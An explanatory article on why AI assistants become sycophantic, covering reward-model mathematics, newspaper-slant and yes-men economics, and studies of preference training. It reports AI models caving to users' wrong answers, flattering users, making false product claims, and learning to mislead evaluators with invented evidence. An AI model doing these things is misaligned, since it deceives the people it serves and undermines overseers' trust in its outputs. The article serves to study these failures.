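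Suppose the user from the betting example thinks an assistant is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a guesser who flips a coin. Since the user is 70% sure of X, they expect an expert to agree 70% of the time and a guesser 50%. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that the assistant is an expert to 58%, and a "no" lowers it to 37.5%. The effect grows with the user's confidence. A user who is 99% sure of X and hears "no" should think there is only a 2% chance that the assistant is an expert. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion, which would make most readers doubt the newspaper.

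This gives newspapers a reason to slant their reports. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an excellent newspaper is always right and an ordinary one is right, say, 90% of the time. If X has a 70% chance of being true, the excellent paper reports X 70% of the time, but an honest ordinary paper reports it only 66% of the time. A paper that reports X therefore seems slightly more likely to be excellent. If readers can never check, the ordinary paper switches about 12% of its "not-X" findings to X, so that it also reports X 70% of the time. A reader who relies on it then bets correctly about 88% of the time, down from 90%.

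Nobody in the model wants slanted news, and it can leave both readers and newspapers worse off. The slant disappears if readers are likely enough to learn the truth later, because a paper shown to be wrong loses its reputation for quality. The model therefore predicts less slant in weather forecasts than in reports from a foreign war. Competition can also reduce slant, since a rival paper may expose the error.

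Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment in which people read studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and rated those that supported their own view as more convincing and better done. In a survey, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. More than 35% of liberals but fewer than 20% of conservatives said the same of National Public Radio. These results fit the model, but people would give the same answers if they simply liked to hear their own opinions, as Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge for the experiment.

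By the same reasoning, someone comparing two AI answers they can't check may sensibly prefer the one that fits what they already believe, even if they don't care about flattery.

### Yes-men

Economists have also studied advisers whose pay depends on the person they advise. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) shows that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively.

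The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for some part of a design. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate. This encourages hard work as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because both are estimating the same number.

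But suppose the employee learns that the boss thinks the answer is 100, when careful work suggests 80. Reporting 95 pays better than reporting 80, and the boss then takes the 95 as support for 100. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

*Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this position should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or to impress their own superiors with how well their staff agree with them. People who use AI assistants also often reveal their opinions first, though probably just because it is a natural way to ask a question.

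Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off between effort and honesty by showing that a well-designed contract can get both from the worker. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed rewards, and subjective evaluation doesn't make them inevitable.

An adviser who disagrees is not necessarily independent. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu argue that someone may defy an instruction because they want to appear talented. They also say that conforming can be honest, because the instruction itself contains information.

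An assistant should take a user's opinion into account for the same reason. Suppose its evidence makes X 10% likely, and it then learns that the user believes X. If the user's opinions of this kind are right 70% of the time, and the user reached this one independently, Bayes' rule moves the assistant from 10% to 21%. The user should also end up at 21% after hearing the assistant's "no", because both then have the same evidence. The assistant should still answer "no", but a little less firmly, since staying at 10% would ignore useful evidence. Moving to 60% would be sycophantic.

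*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components inside a model, so training an assistant to be less sycophantic risks reducing useful updating too.

*BASIL* (2025) compares models' beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. Sycophancy generally increased the error when a model was changing its beliefs too much, but usually reduced it when the model was changing them too little, because social pressure happened to push it in the right direction. In the example above, an assistant that stayed at 12% would become more accurate if sycophancy moved it to 20%, without getting any better at weighing evidence.

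## How a reward model learned from comparisons treats agreement

The standard formula for comparisons shows that a reward model can take marginal value into account, even though preference data record only which answer a rater chose. In this it differs from a recommender that learns from star ratings, which ignores marginal value.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that

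chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. An answer's reward minus the other's equals the natural logarithm of its odds of winning.

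*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes how OpenAI trained a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the training penalises the reward model by −log(the probability it gave to the contractor's choice). The penalty is about 0.13 when that probability is 88% and about 2.1 when it is 12%.

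Developers then train the assistant to score highly, but they also penalise it for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model may be unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The assistant's target is

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Steck used to compare genre shares. The penalty weight β sets how much drift costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution, in which the best new probability of each answer is proportional to

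starting probability × *e*^(reward ÷ β)

They used this result to train an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, both methods produce the same assistant.

### Why the baseline cancels

Suppose the user who wrongly thinks a medicine is safe with alcohol will have a wellbeing of 1 if they get no answer, because they will drink and feel ill. Answering "yes" leaves their wellbeing at 1 and answering "no" raises it to 3, so the marginal values are 0 and 2.

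A rater who judged marginal value would compare 0 with 2, and one who judged how well off the user ends up would compare 1 with 3. The difference is 2 either way, so the formula predicts that "no" wins 88% of the time for both raters. In general,

V(*a*₁ given *s*) − V(*a*₂ given *s*) = U(*s* with *a*₁) − U(*s* with *a*₂)

because the baseline U(*s*) appears in both marginal values and cancels. It makes no difference in training either. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best assistant.

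The comparison doesn't show whether any answer was worth giving. If the user already knows everything the answers contain, one of them still gets the highest score. This matters less for an assistant, which usually has to reply anyway, than for a recommender that could use the space for something else.

So the ranking would be right if raters judged how well off each answer would leave the user. They might fail to because they mistake a match for quality, know different things from the user, or have to judge before the answer has had any effect.

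### Mistaking a match for quality

As Gentzkow and Shapiro showed for newspapers, someone who can't check a source may reasonably think better of it when it fits their beliefs. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of X and chooses "yes" over "no" 70% of the time. The reward model learns to score "yes" about 0.85 higher than "no", even when X is false.

A reward model learns to favour agreement with the user only if the ratings shift with the user's opinion. If the same rater judges answers for everybody, "yes" gets the higher reward whether the user believes X or not-X, so the model isn't yet rewarding sycophancy.

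When people rate answers to their own questions, the rater automatically shares the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic assistants than ratings from independent people, but they don't test this. They also point out that a rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still prefer an answer because it seems supportive.

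Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased. So people don't always recognise agreement as flattery, which makes it hard to correct their preference for agreement by asking them to reward only quality.

### Raters who know different things

OpenAI's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that they could misjudge what those people wanted. They could also misjudge what those people knew. A rater who already knows a drug's dangers may find a long warning tedious, even though the user who asked has never heard of those dangers.

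Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for this kind of information, which affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's data. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it far more than it helps the others.

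Suppose 80% of students benefit only from the other content, gaining 1 unit each, while 20% benefit only from the grant information, gaining 10 units each. The grant information is then worth 2 units on average and the other content 0.8. But each student's choice counts once, regardless of how much they gain, so the other content wins 80% of comparisons and the reward model scores it about 1.39 higher.

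With more than two answers, the results can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair comes up equally often, the learned rewards rank answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule. Suppose raters compare three answers to a mistaken user:

| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agreement | Gentle correction | Blunt correction |
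| 40% | Gentle correction | Blunt correction | Agreement |

Agreement beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Gentle correction beats agreement 40% of the time and blunt correction every time, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks gentle correction first, even though most raters prefer agreement to gentle correction. Without the blunt answer, it would rank agreement first.

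Whether a reward model favours agreement can depend on which other answers the developer includes. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a reward model matches the Borda count exactly only if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and is flexible enough to fit them.

### Judging before anything has happened

OpenAI at first asked its contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Helpfulness ratings have a similar problem, since the benefit of advice often depends on what happens after someone follows it.

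In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the customer's decision, and another on ratings given after the rater had learned more about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customer and supplied the training ratings. They then recruited 200 people to try the two versions, giving each person a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution.

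| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and positive for buying a suitable product, up to 1 for the cheapest. So customers of the first version would have done better, on average, by buying nothing. Yet right after deciding, they were about as satisfied as the other group.

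In one example, the first version falsely told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. That false claim is closer to a sales pitch than to sycophancy, and the effect on sycophancy was small. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 70.0%, and training on later ratings lowered it to 66.7%.

Time pressure makes judging an answer even harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, the reward model learned from people who judged without a time limit. Training on its scores barely improved accuracy, but evaluators accepted the assistant's answers 6.0 percentage points more often. On questions the assistant got wrong both before and after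 training, they accepted 65.1% of its answers, up from 41.0%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

The trained assistant had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The user expressed no opinion in these questions, so the assistant wasn't agreeing with anyone. But the experiment shows that a model can learn through training to exploit weaknesses in people's judgement, even when nobody intends it.

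### How a small tilt grows

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(0.20 ÷ β). If the starting model agrees half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, which means 88% agreement. The table shows other cases.

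| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

When β is 1, an assistant that starts out agreeing 50% of the time ends up agreeing exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the formula for this case. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times the share of comparisons it wins, so an answer that the starting model never gives still has a probability of zero.

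But developers normally use a much smaller β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. It calculates that if 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the trained assistant gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. *RLBFF* (2025) tested 0.01 and 0.05 and found that 0.01 worked better. At 0.01, the 55% preference would in theory lead to almost total agreement.

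These calculations assume that the reward model learns the 55% preference exactly and that training reaches the mathematical optimum. Real training may stop well short of that optimum. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues that standard training magnifies small quirks in the data. If so, the learned lead could be larger than 0.20.

The calculations also assume that the rewards keep their original scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled the rewards to a variance of 1 before applying the penalty. If rescaling halved the lead, agreement at a β of 0.1 would rise to only 73%, so penalty weights from different projects aren't directly comparable.

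The most important assumption is that the answers are otherwise equal. If raters value agreement at 0.2 and accuracy at 1, an accurate correction scores 0.8 higher than an inaccurate answer that agrees. With β at 0.1, training then reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to about 0.03%. Training magnifies raters' preference for accuracy as well as their small preference for agreement, so the result depends on which is stronger for a particular question.

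### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues, who published their paper in February 2026, work out the general condition. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief. For any one question, let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let M be the average of *e*^(reward ÷ β) for a group of answers. Then, at the optimum,

change in agreement = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (M for agreeing answers − M for corrections) ÷ M for all answers

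So training increases sycophancy if M is higher for agreeing answers, and reduces it if M is higher for corrections. The change is small if the starting model already answers almost the same way every time.

They prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers favours whichever kind of answer is more common among the top scores.

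When β is very large, training changes the assistant only slightly, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the average reward for agreeing is higher exactly when the log odds of agreement beating correction are positive on average.

Agreeing answers can win more than half their comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than a correction's.

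The average can also be misleading. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. At a more typical 0.1, it rises from 50% to 98%, because the assistant learns to avoid the bad agreeing answers and give the other agreeing ones. Shapira and colleagues describe an opposite case, where a few exceptionally good corrections have little effect under weak training but dominate under strong training.

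Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The paper's last result on reward learning guarantees that the reward will still favour agreement if the average log odds are large enough compared with the model's errors. For small tilts, the model must be very accurate. If all the win rates are between 10% and 90%, the guarantee covers a tilt of 0.20 only if the model's predictions are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average.

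### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." They had language models write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

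These percentages are rough. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by giving the language models different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to a more encouraging style. They also included some questions where agreement isn't clearly a mistake, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and has the user suggest blue.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports similar rates for reward models of different sizes, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports larger differences between models. It measured how often reward models that had picked the right answer switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the rate was 55.3% for DeBERTa, an older type of model that Shapira and colleagues also used. It was 34.6% for a small model from the newer Skywork-Qwen family and 21.9% for a larger one. But another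 newer model had a rate of 75.6% on a set of maths questions, so newer reward models aren't reliably better.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the average scores predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it where corrections had scored higher. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers, though a different language model wrote the new answers.

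They also compared a publicly available assistant before and after preference training and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This fits their account, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that rewarding agreement caused the change.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. When a user's belief is false, it subtracts this amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

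penalty = β × ln(M for agreeing answers ÷ M for corrections)

If the result is negative, there is no penalty. In the 55% example, the penalty equals the 0.20 lead, so agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%. The paper proves that, among assistants no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation, so they also suggest a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. They didn't train an assistant with either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

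To use the correction, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer supports the user only through what it leaves out. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage warranted agreement too. The correction only stops sycophancy from rising, so if the starting model agrees with half of all false beliefs, the corrected model will still agree with half of them.

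It also applies only to agreement with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models also change their answers to fit claims from other sources, especially ones described as trustworthy. When the user and another source supported different wrong answers, models gave the other source's answer more often than the user's. A reward for pleasing the user wouldn't explain that, so at least some of what looks like sycophancy may come from a more general tendency to rely on whatever is in the prompt.

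## Where agreement enters in training: preference data, example answers and profiles

By 2021, some researchers suspected that training on human judgements would produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in the assistants and the preference data. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all five. In one test, they asked a factual question, then said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

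All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers checked whether such feedback rewards agreement. They used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the others held constant. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that helped most, and truthfulness also helped.

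"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 versions, as picked by a reward model. The test therefore shows that a very good sycophantic answer can outscore a true one, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary one does.

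During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But this kind of sycophancy fell when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from another assistant. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The researchers therefore conclude only that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

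### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

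Thumbs ratings have two of the weaknesses discussed in the previous section, because people rate answers to their own questions, usually before acting on them. Small trials before the release didn't reveal the problem either, because users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The episode is still weak evidence about what caused the sycophancy. The same update changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI reports no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs ratings. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, so rewards can also have that effect.

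### Do raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong?

The HH-RLHF analysis didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an automated grader to separate the two.

The grader is a language model. It first gives each claim the user makes one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the assistant's response to that claim on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the label and the rating, so validating a claim counts as inappropriate agreement if the claim is invalid but not if it is valid.

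Suppose a tenant's daughter became ill after the landlord ignored black mould, and the tenant now plans to post bad reviews from several fake accounts. An answer can acknowledge the tenant's anger without being sycophantic, but it shouldn't go along with the fake reviews.

To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers themselves. The grader's label matched the majority's on 275 of them. The other 24 were all answers that the grader flagged and the majority accepted, so the grader flagged 155 answers in total, compared with the majority's 131. Its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high, though comparisons between two conditions should be less affected.

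The study covered 41,783 graded instances from three sets of preference data. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers act as the user. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other answer in the pair.

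| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
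| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF fairly well but not Chatbot Arena, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could well learn to reward answers that endorse people's mistaken moral judgements.

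Calling the preference for agreement "weak" may also be misleading. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Training can turn even a 55% preference into near-constant agreement if the answers are otherwise equally good.

The answers compared here often weren't equally good. Sharma and colleagues had tried to hold truthfulness and detail constant, but this study didn't. In Chatbot Arena, an agreeable answer may have won because it came from a better model. The researchers also didn't train a model on these comparisons, so they don't know what one would learn from them. Even data that reward agreement only when the user is correct could teach a reward model to score agreement highly in general.

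### What reward models have learned

One way to find out is to test existing reward models. *One Bias After Another* measured how often they drop a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The previous section gave a few of these "cave rates", and the table shows them for all five models across four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Cave rate, all questions | Lowest and highest by question set | Favoured the right answer when the user suggested it |
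|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 55–87% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 27–76% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 34–60% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 12–51% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 20–37% | 96% |

All five models often switched to the user's answer, but the last column suggests that the user's opinion didn't cause every switch. DeBERTa had picked the right answer to every one of its questions before the user gave an opinion. When the user then suggested the right answer, DeBERTa picked it only 60% of the time. Its choices evidently change a lot whenever the prompt changes, which probably accounts for some of its 63%.

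The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their cave rates range from 24% to 43%. So the size or type of the original language model must affect the rate, not just the preference data.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then deleting it. Similar edits reduced the models' biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but this one had bad side effects. On one set of questions, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's cave rate from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut how often the model accepted a user's valid correction, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's cave rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

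### Judges that follow a rubric

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that judges answers by a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can reward sycophancy. They searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

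For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the first group and 36.93% in the second. This gap of 2.95 points was still growing, up from 0.34 at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

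Only the rubric varied within each pair, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which is good evidence that a badly worded rubric can cause sycophancy. The result doesn't show how common such rubrics are, because the researchers chose these values to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

### Measuring sycophancy after each stage

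If human preferences are the main cause, assistants should become much more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports a test of this on three fairly small models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. It used three benchmarks:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about maths or medicine after increasingly forceful rebuttals.
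- The Perez benchmark describes a user's background and opinions, then measures how often the model takes the user's side. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures habits such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful assumptions.

The table gives the scores in per cent. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
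|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
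| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

The 92% figure makes preference training look slightly better than it should on the Perez benchmark, because a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3's base model was already 22.1 points above neutral. Supervised fine-tuning added 12.7 points and preference training another 7.2, so about 83% of the excess over neutral measured after preference training was already present before it began. OLMo 3 gained 13.9 points on this benchmark between supervised fine-tuning and its final version, but 11.7 of those came after preference training, from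 a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always increase sycophancy either. It produced the large increase on ELEPHANT, but all three models scored lower on SycEval after fine-tuning than before.

The researchers then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, the example answers and the preference data scored about the same. But training used 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning.

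This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Preference training learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so their average score matters less. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models. The highest-scoring datasets were also full of words like "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful tone.

### A larger effect in the same model

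*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked the model 1,000 exam questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 messages of varying force. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

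OLMo's preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers complied with the user's request. For nearly half the pairs, OLMo's developers treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone judging which was better.

But the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on these pairs, it gave up correct answers 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%. Both runs used the same questions and answers, so the result is strong evidence that the labels caused the difference. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters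 of the variation in the student's sycophancy.

So preference training can increase sycophancy even if no person prefers agreement. The effect depends on the data. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced the model's sycophancy on this test, but training on answers from the same two Qwen models more than doubled it.

### Why the stage studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how much the user influences it and on how firmly it held the answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions:

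lead = log(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%. Its lead is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 is enough to change its answer. A fine-tuned model that gives the same two answers 97% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6 and would keep its answer even after a push of 3. The user influenced the fine-tuned model twice as much, but a count of changed answers would make it look less sycophantic.

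Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. This deference must therefore come from the original training on text, before any example answers or preference data.

When a user objected to an answer in conversation without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept the answer. Every fine-tuned version gave it up more often than its base model did, including those that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. When the user named another answer, most fine-tuned models abandoned firmly held answers almost as often as doubtful ones. Under Bayes' rule, a firm belief should be harder to overturn, so this looks more like obedience than learning from the user.

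These findings may explain why base models scored so high on SycEval. Its rebuttals include reasons and citations, so a base model could change its answer to match claims in the prompt, even if a simple objection would not have changed it. The models all had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Who wrote the example answers?

Even if sycophancy appears during supervised fine-tuning, human preferences could still be the original source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that leading AI models wrote a sizable part of the example answers for the three models it covers. Those leading models had already been trained on preferences, so they may have passed on sycophancy they learned from people's judgements. OpenAI also uses example answers from existing models, as well as human-written ones.

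Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that imitation can make a model more sycophantic. They trained OLMo 3 to copy the chosen answers from its preference data, without comparing them with the rejected ones. Sycophancy still rose, though by less than half as much as with preference training. So ordinary-looking answers seem able to pass on some of a teacher model's sycophancy. This doesn't show where the sycophancy began, because the teacher might have acquired it from its own example answers.

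A developer could test whether human preferences indirectly make a model sycophantic by training several copies of one base model, each on a different teacher's answers to the same questions. The teachers would be a model before its own preference training, the same model after it, and a group of people. If only the preference-trained teacher's answers made the copies sycophantic, human preferences would be indirectly responsible.

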